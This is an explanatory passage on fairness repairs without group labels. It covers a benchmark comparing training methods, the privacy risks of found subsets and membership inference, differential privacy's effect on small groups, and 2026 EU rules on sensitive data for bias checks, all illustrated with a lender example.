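Papers on new methods often compare them with a weak baseline. Tan and colleagues tried to prevent this when they compared ordinary training with 13 alternatives on six datasets of people and on Waterbirds. They tuned ordinary training as carefully as the alternatives, trying 100 to 200 combinations of settings for each method and dataset. For each group, they found the best accuracy any ordinary model had achieved. Their baseline was the ordinary model that came closest to matching the best accuracy for both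 groups.

They then sorted the alternatives into four categories: better for both groups, better only for the worse-served group, better only for the well-served group, and worse for both. Twelve of the 13 methods use group labels, one of them only in validation and the rest in training. These twelve produced 83 results on the test data, one short of a full set because one method can't handle one of the datasets. Both groups did better than under ordinary training in 22 results, and both did worse in 39. Many of the differences are small, but the results are discouraging given that these methods had group labels, which the lender lacks.

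The exception was RandAugment, which uses no group labels in training. It makes random changes to the training images, such as rotating or shifting them, and has no fairness aim. Both groups did at least as well as under ordinary training on all seven datasets. These are average scores across the datasets, with AUC for the two medical ones and accuracy for the rest:

| Method | Everyone | Worse-served group |
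|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| RandAugment | 83.2 | 81.2 |
| Balancing by resampling | 82.6 | 80.3 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| Refitting the last layer on balanced data | 82.3 | 80.2 |
| FSCL (similar representations across groups) | 82.8 | 81.0 |

With RandAugment, the accuracy gap between the groups widened on five of the seven datasets because the better-served group gained more. This is fairness without harm in the literal sense, but it contradicts Tan and colleagues' description of RandAugment as consistently improving parity.

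Results on Waterbirds again gave too rosy a picture. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy in the worse-served group there from 84.2% to 89.1%. On FairFace, where the task is to classify faces by ethnicity, the same method lowered it from 66.3% to 62.5%. (The groups on Waterbirds are the two backgrounds, not the four combinations of bird and background, so these figures look better than the usual ones.)

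The benchmark offers little direct evidence about searching for hidden groups, because it doesn't include ARL, JTT, XRM, VFair or DAFH, and the researchers used group labels to choose the final version of every model, including the ordinary ones and those with RandAugment. A developer without labels can still use some of the findings. Starting from a pretrained network improved overall performance without harming either group, and the choice of optimiser, the procedure that updates the model, mattered more than batch size or the depth of the network. RandAugment wouldn't help a lender whose data are in a table.

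Tan and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without training them on the tasks. Larger models were usually more accurate, but their gaps weren't reliably smaller. Averaged over five datasets, the gap for LLaVA-1.6 grew from 3.9 points in the smallest version to 7.3 in the largest. The gap for Gemma 3 was 10.5 points in the small version, 2.1 in the medium and 3.2 in the large. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

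### Simple balancing

Balancing gives each group equal influence by repeating examples from small groups, discarding some from large ones or changing the weights of examples. In the benchmark it did about as well as Group DRO, a more complicated method that uses the same labels. Earlier results are mostly consistent with this. In the D3M experiments, discarding examples came close to Group DRO on blond hair, but not on age. Weighting by group size beat ARL on one of ARL's three datasets.

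Any new method should therefore have to beat both a well-tuned ordinary model and simple balancing. Few of the papers on hidden groups make both comparisons.

Unlike balancing by group, balancing by outcome needs no group labels, and it worked well on CivilComments. The lender could try balancing repaid and defaulted loans, but it should check the errors in district 7 afterwards. If most of its past applicants repaid, giving the two outcomes equal weight makes defaults count for more, and the classifier may turn away even more people in the district who would have repaid.

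## What it costs in privacy

Methods that need no group labels offer some privacy protection. The usual argument for this is that a lender that never records ethnicity cannot leak it, sell it or hand it to the police. But a subset found by these methods can still reveal much of what the missing label would have, and improving the model's performance on a small subset can make it reveal who was in its training data.

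### What a found subset reveals

In the loan example, 10% of applicants are in group B, but the share is 58% among the 120 people in the district 7 slice and 3.4% among everyone else. Anyone who sees that an applicant is in the slice, and knows roughly who lives in the district, can guess that person's ethnicity much more accurately. This is possible even if the lender has no ethnicity data, because a census table gives the district's ethnic makeup.

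Much of this information was already in the files, where anyone with access could look up the district, so a slice with one or two conditions reveals little new. A neural network's score that combines forty columns is more worrying, because it may correlate with ethnicity more closely than any single column does, and nobody could tell from the score itself.

People in the slice also never had a chance to refuse being put there. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), use the term *privacy dependency* for cases where one person's privacy depends on what similar people disclose. They point out that a system can sort people into what amounts to an ethnic category without naming the category or asking anyone. An applicant who declines to state an ethnicity still ends up in the slice if the rest of their record fits.

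Publishing the slice reveals more because its definition includes the outcome, so anyone who learns that a neighbour is in it also learns that the neighbour repaid. The error counts can also reveal whom the classifier misjudged. Suppose the lender reports 42 errors among 120 members, and then 41 among 119 after one customer has asked it to delete their data. Anyone who knows which customer left can tell that the classifier misjudged them. If a cluster of five applicants has an error rate of 100%, a single report is enough to show that the classifier misjudged all five.

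### Membership inference

In a *membership inference* attack, somebody who has a person's record tries to work out whether it was in a particular dataset. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) note in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* that the attacker may use a trained model or only statistics derived from the data, so a published table of slices can be a target too. Membership can itself be sensitive, since anyone in the COMPAS data, for example, has a criminal record.

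The simplest attack relies on the fact that models tend to have lower losses on examples they trained on. The attacker computes the model's loss on the record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold. A stronger version, the *likelihood ratio attack*, first trains many imitation models, half of them with the record and half without it. It then compares two probabilities:

Λ = P(model's score | record was in training) / P(model's score | record was not)

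The score is the model's log-odds for the right answer, the same output that D3M uses. Suppose that for one applicant, the imitation models trained with her record have an average score of 2.0 and those trained without it average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The lender's classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.86, which is a score of 1.8. That score is about 27 times as likely if her record was in the training data as if it was not.

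Introspective self-play, one of the repair methods, finds underrepresented examples by comparing networks that saw an example with networks that didn't. Membership inference attacks use almost the same comparison, so the examples that stand out as rare are also the ones an attacker can most easily identify as training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people with few close neighbours in a model's representation are exposed even when the model is not overfitted. Stopping training early, as JTT does, may therefore not be enough to protect them.

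Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, give a rough mathematical reason. If what a model learns about a group comes mostly from that group's own members, removing one of them changes the model's output for that person by an amount proportional to

1/n_g

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group. Each of the lender's 100 applicants in B then has about nine times as much influence on predictions for B as each of the 900 in A has on predictions for A.

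Extra weight doesn't change this if every member of the group gets the same amount, because each still supplies 1% of the group's total. But a method like JTT gives extra weight only to the people the model misjudged. If the 40 misjudged members of B count ten times and the other 60 count once, each of the 40 supplies 10/460 of the group's weight, or 2.2%. Reweighting can also make attacks harder if it helps the model learn a general pattern for the group, because the model then depends less on any one member. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

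### What fairness training did to privacy

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran the first of these experiments. They trained models with and without a requirement of equal error rates across groups, then attacked both with the threshold method. They measured privacy risk as the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that the attack identifies correctly, so random guessing scores 0.5.

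On artificial data, the worst-served subgroup was about 2% of the population. Fairness training raised accuracy in this subgroup from 47.8% to 81.2% on the training data, but only from 41.6% to 53.8% on the test data, so much of the improvement was memorisation. The subgroup's privacy risk rose from 0.607 to 0.683, while the risk for the other subgroups hardly changed.

Among the main results on real data, privacy risk increased most for law students. In the version of the data split by race, the risk in the worst-served subgroup rose from 0.711 to 0.818, while test accuracy there rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%. Judging by its size, this subgroup consisted of white students with the unfavourable outcome. For students from the non-white minority with the same outcome, the risk rose only from 0.726 to 0.745, and test accuracy fell.

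Chang and Shokri also found two cases in which fairness reduced privacy little or not at all, but the resulting models were hardly worth using. One method achieved equality on the artificial data by levelling down, lowering a better-served subgroup's training accuracy from 85.6% to 48.4%. The privacy risk in the worst-served subgroup fell from 0.639 to 0.55 because the model no longer fitted anyone's data closely. On the law data, very simple decision trees also leaked less, but they predicted the unfavourable outcome badly for both groups.

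The attacks were deliberately strong, since they used the best possible threshold for each subgroup. On the artificial data, separate thresholds raised the attack's accuracy on the fair model's worst-served subgroup from 60.8% to 69.2%. A published list of the subsets found would give an attacker subgroups to set separate thresholds for.

### Later tests

The 2026 audit by Suleymanov and colleagues covers ten versions of six real datasets, five fairness methods and several kinds of model. Smaller subgroups consistently leaked more, but fairness training did not always make this worse. Exponentiated gradient reduction, the general approach that Chang and Shokri had found harmful, was one of the methods that reduced the risk for some subgroups. The effect seems to depend on the model and the size of the subgroup, so a developer would need to run the attack to know how fairness training changes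 the risk.

Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, tested the shortcut datasets. They used the likelihood ratio attack and measured how many training members it caught at a fixed rate of false alarms, about 3% on Waterbirds and 0.1% on the others. The last three columns show the worst-served group under three kinds of training:

| Dataset | Comparison group, ordinary training | Worst-served group, ordinary training | Group DRO | Last layer refitted on balanced data |
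|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.1% | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.2% |
| CelebA | 0.27% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| MultiNLI | 5.9% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| CivilComments | 0.10% | 0.44% | 0.43% | 0.32% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 7.5% | 6.3% | – | 6.4% |

On Waterbirds, the attack did no better than guessing for the comparison group, catching 3.1% of members at a 3% false-alarm rate. In the group where the model performed worst, it caught ten times that share. An audit that reported only the average would miss this difference, just as average accuracy can hide a high error rate in one group.

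Robust training left the exposure almost unchanged, which suggests that helping a small group does not always expose it further. But Zhang and colleagues built all their imitation models with ordinary training, even when they attacked a model trained with Group DRO, and an attacker who copied the actual training method might do better. Zhang and colleagues also found that Group DRO memorised the exceptions on Waterbirds somewhat more than ordinary training did.

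Both methods in that test need group labels. Zhang and colleagues expect label-free methods to behave similarly, because most also reweight or resample examples, but the researchers did not test any. Methods such as JTT and ARL concentrate weight on individuals or regions with high losses, so they could well leak more.

A company that replaces an unfair model also gives attackers two versions to compare. For *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 400 models on three collections of face photographs, with nine majority images for every minority one. Under existing attacks, the fair models leaked less than the originals, partly because their predictions were less confident on most of the training data. But fairness training tended to raise scores for training images from the majority and lower them for those from the minority,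 while images outside the training data showed no such split. Attacks that used both models' predictions were better at detecting whether an image was in the training data and at guessing traits such as sex.

The lender would face the same problem after a repair. If one applicant's predicted chance of repaying rises from 0.45 to 0.65 and most other applicants' scores barely change, an observer can guess that the applicant is in the repaired subset, and so has a 58% chance of being in B.

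### Differential privacy and small groups

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect a result. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as training a model or publishing a count, and let d and d′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(d) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(d′) in S) + δ

The privacy parameter ε sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε at 1, one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 2.7. If δ is zero and members and non-members are equally common, a membership attack can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 52% with ε at 0.1 and 73% with ε at 1. Neural networks are often trained with ε between 1 and 10. At 6 the limit is 99.8%, so the formal guarantee is weak, though such a model may still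 resist real attacks.

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is, at each step, to shorten any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then add random noise to the sum of the gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that this can hurt small groups. They trained models on handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500. Adding privacy protection, with ε at 6.23, lowered accuracy from 97% to 77% on eights and from 99% to 98% on twos.

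A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights. Early in training, the average gradient for eights had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. A limit of 1 cuts a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth of its length, but one of length 3 only to a third, so shortening slows learning most on eights, where the model still has the most to learn. Shortening gradients without adding noise lowered accuracy on eights only to 93%, and most of the loss in accuracy came from combining the two.

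Private training also makes repairs harder. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that developers can't simply combine it with overweighting. If the lender counts a record ten times, it must either shorten the record's gradient after weighting, which cancels much of the extra weight, or add ten times as much noise. Methods that need thousands of passes over the data also weaken the privacy guarantee, because each pass uses some of the privacy budget.

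Later results are more mixed. In one experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 points on the common classes and 68 points on the rare one. On two tabular datasets, including Adult, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 result that the difference in accuracy loss between groups can disappear if developers tune the training settings for privacy instead of reusing the ordinary ones. It also notes that very strict privacy can shrink the gap by making the model more random for everyone, another case of levelling down.

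The effect of privacy on fairness also depends on how much data there is. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) cites a proof that the difference in fairness between private and ordinary models shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, so small datasets remain a problem. Suleymanov and colleagues report that private training left some subgroups with acceptable accuracy, while accuracy for others, often the underrepresented ones, fell to near random.

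### How noise blurs the search

Differential privacy can also protect the results of a search. To publish a private count, the lender adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 if ε is 0.1. An error of 10 is 50% of a subset of 20 people but 0.5% of a subset of 2,000.

The district 7 slice, with 42 errors among 120 people, would still stand out with this noise added. If noise lowered the errors to 32 and raised the membership to 130, the published error rate would still be about 25%, almost three times the average. But this assumes that the lender already knows which slice to check. If it publishes counts for 2,000 rules with a total ε of 1, each count gets an ε of 0.0005 and the noise averages 2,000, twice the number of applicants. More careful accounting of the privacy loss reduces the noise to a few hundred, which is still far too much.

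The lender could instead add noise to every count privately and announce only the rule with the most errors, which uses much less of the privacy budget. But if the noise averages 10 in size, the largest of 2,000 noise values will typically be around 70, well above the slice's 42 real errors, so the announced rule would probably be one whose count happened to get a lot of noise. With 100,000 applicants and the same proportions, the slice would contain 4,200 errors and the search would find it easily. Counts for groups that don't overlap, such as a single table of districts, also use little of the budget, because each person affects only one count.

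*Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (Vologdin, Tao and Gilad, 2026) proposes three scores for measuring unfairness in a dataset under differential privacy. The first measures how strongly a protected trait and an outcome are linked, the second estimates how many records would have to change to remove the link, and the third measures how much the most influential records contribute to it.

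For the first score, the natural choice would be mutual information, but a single record can change it too much, so hiding one person would take a lot of noise. Vologdin and colleagues replace it with a version based on *total variation distance*, which in its usual form is

½ · Σ |P(trait, outcome) − P(trait) · P(outcome)|

Suppose a lender approves 80% of group A, 50% of group B, and 77% of applicants overall. Approved members of B make up 5% of applicants, but they would make up 7.7% if approval didn't depend on group. The other three combinations of group and decision also differ by 2.7 points, so the distance, which is half the sum of the four differences, is 0.054. Among 1,000 applicants, one record can change the distance by at most about 0.003, and a little noise is enough to hide that change.

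In experiments on five datasets, the private scores stayed close to the scores without noise. The private scores don't solve the lender's problem, because someone must have data on the protected trait to compute them. They also measure association, which isn't always unfair, as with the link between education and income. But they could help a trusted body that has the labels and wants to publish a result without exposing anyone.

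### The law in December 2026

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest. Article 9 does not cover sex or age, so a European lender can hold data on them under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

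A found subset may fall under Article 9 too. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some people in publicly funded posts to declare their interests, which an authority published online. The court held that publishing the name of a person's partner counts as processing sensitive data, because it can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a flag for membership of the district 7 slice might count as data on ethnicity. The court didn't specify how strong an inference must be, and a 58% chance is a much weaker inference than a partner's name usually allows. The lender would find its position harder to defend if it had studied the slice because it suspected a link with ethnicity.

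EU law now contains a broader exception that allows the use of sensitive data for bias checks. The original AI Act gave this exception only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop them or put them on the market. In November 2025, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed extending it to other developers and users of AI. The EU's data protection bodies replied in January 2026 that such use should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, the National Law Review reported.

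Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as a press release on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) vote records. The result is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July and now in force. It deletes the old exception and adds a new Article 4a, which keeps the standard of strict necessity. Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet these conditions:

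- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the data have up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The holder deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
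- The holder records why it needed the data and why nothing else would do.

Article 4a's condition on other data matters most for methods without group labels. If a lender could establish whether there is ethnic bias by searching for subsets where the model performs poorly, it would have no right to collect ethnicity under the article. A search alone can't establish this, as the two worlds with identical records show, so the lender has a good argument for asking for ethnicity. That argument would be weaker if suitable aggregate statistics were available.

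Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use under the AI Act. The new regulation postpones the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, but lets providers use Article 4a earlier to prepare. For other AI systems, and for companies that only use a high-risk system, Article 4a gives permission but creates no duty to look for bias.

The GDPR has not changed yet. A separate data omnibus would amend it, and EU governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org. In mid-November the site still described the GDPR changes as planned.

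US credit rules generally ban lenders from asking about race for car loans but require them to ask for home loans. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that in many fields the law restricts only asking about a trait, not using it to check for discrimination. This encourages organisations to guess people's race without their knowledge. The exception for self-tests is more useful for checking for discrimination because it lets a lender ask people openly.

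### Ways to measure a gap without holding the labels

Statistics from a trusted body are the least intrusive option, and in the Dutch student grant audit they were enough to reveal a problem. They tend to understate it, however. Suppose a statistics office tells the lender that B makes up 70 of the 120 people in the district 7 slice and 30 of the 880 others. The lender knows the error rates of both sets, 35% and 4.9%, but must assume that within each set the classifier treats A and B alike. Its estimate for B is then

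(70 × 35% + 30 × 4.9%) / 100 = 26%

The true error rate is 5% for A and 40% for B, a gap of 35 points. The lender would estimate A's rate at 6.6% and see a gap of only 19 points, because B has a higher error rate than A even inside the slice. Guessing each person's ethnicity from surname and address, as LinkedIn does, can cause the same kind of estimation error.

Encrypted computation can give the exact figure. In one version, each applicant's device turns the answer to "Are you in B?" into a 1 or a 0 and splits it into two random-looking numbers, for example 7,341 and −7,340 for a 1. In real systems the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so their size reveals nothing. One number goes to the lender and the other to an independent organisation. Each party adds up its numbers for the 85 applicants the classifier misjudged, and the two totals sum to 40, the number of those applicants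 who are in B. Doing the same for all 1,000 applicants gives 100, the total number in B. The lender learns that B's error rate is 40%, but neither party has seen anybody's answer.

The scheme depends on the parties not secretly pooling their numbers. Even then, the totals can reveal information about a customer if someone compares them before and after that customer leaves. Adding noise that averages 10 to both totals would help, and the result would still typically fall between 27% and 56%, well above A's rate. How the scheme fits with Article 4a is less clear, because the article bars any other party from receiving the data, and the courts would have to decide whether one half of a split answer counts as the data.

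Encryption also doesn't correct for missing answers, since it only gives an exact count of the people who reply. A small sample of people who consent has the same weakness, but it exposes fewer people, and the lender could delete the answers after the test.

Company schemes combine several of these ideas. LinkedIn, for example, mixes guesses with noisy survey answers. Andrus and Villeneuve mention that Airbnb and Meta have begun to explore having a third party hold the data. Labels that other people assign, for instance from a photograph, may suit a service like Airbnb, which is concerned with how hosts perceive guests, but they are a poor substitute when what matters is how people identify themselves. Guesses like LinkedIn's, which are limited to census categories, also hide differences between communities, such as Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders.

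### Whether collecting labels protects or endangers minorities

The case for collecting labels is that discrimination is hard to prove without them. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a familiar cycle in which a company releases a system, individuals expose egregious discrimination, and the company hastily redesigns it. Less obvious harm may never come to light. They also cite the early COVID-19 pandemic, when most state and local records in the US left out race, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

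The argument against collecting group labels is that the same records can help someone harm the group. Government agencies increasingly ask companies for their data, and US immigration authorities have bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Organisations also find new uses for data they already hold. In 2019 the US government developed a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. In March 2020 it told prisons to use the tool to decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although it had not designed the tool for that purpose.

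People who expect such uses of their data may withhold it. After news broke that the dating app Grindr had shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer users disclosed it. If members of B react the same way, the lender's sample will leave out those who feel most at risk.

Andrus and Villeneuve mainly object to letting the organisation under suspicion control the data, because it can then choose a convenient definition of fairness, adjust its system slightly and declare the problem solved. Rather than ruling out collection, they suggest *data cooperatives*, in which people pool and govern their data together, and *data trusts*, in which an independent trustee does so on their behalf. Either could work with encrypted computation. They concede that such bodies are unlikely to appear unless somebody compels companies to use them.

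Searching without labels avoids some of these dangers. A stolen list of the 100 members of B would identify every one of them, while a stolen list of the district 7 slice would contain 70 of them and 50 other people. A court would care about that difference, but someone willing to harm the other 50 might not. Searching without labels may also give applicants less control than asking them for their group, because they usually don't know that a found subset exists, whereas they know about a form they fill in and can refuse or correct it.
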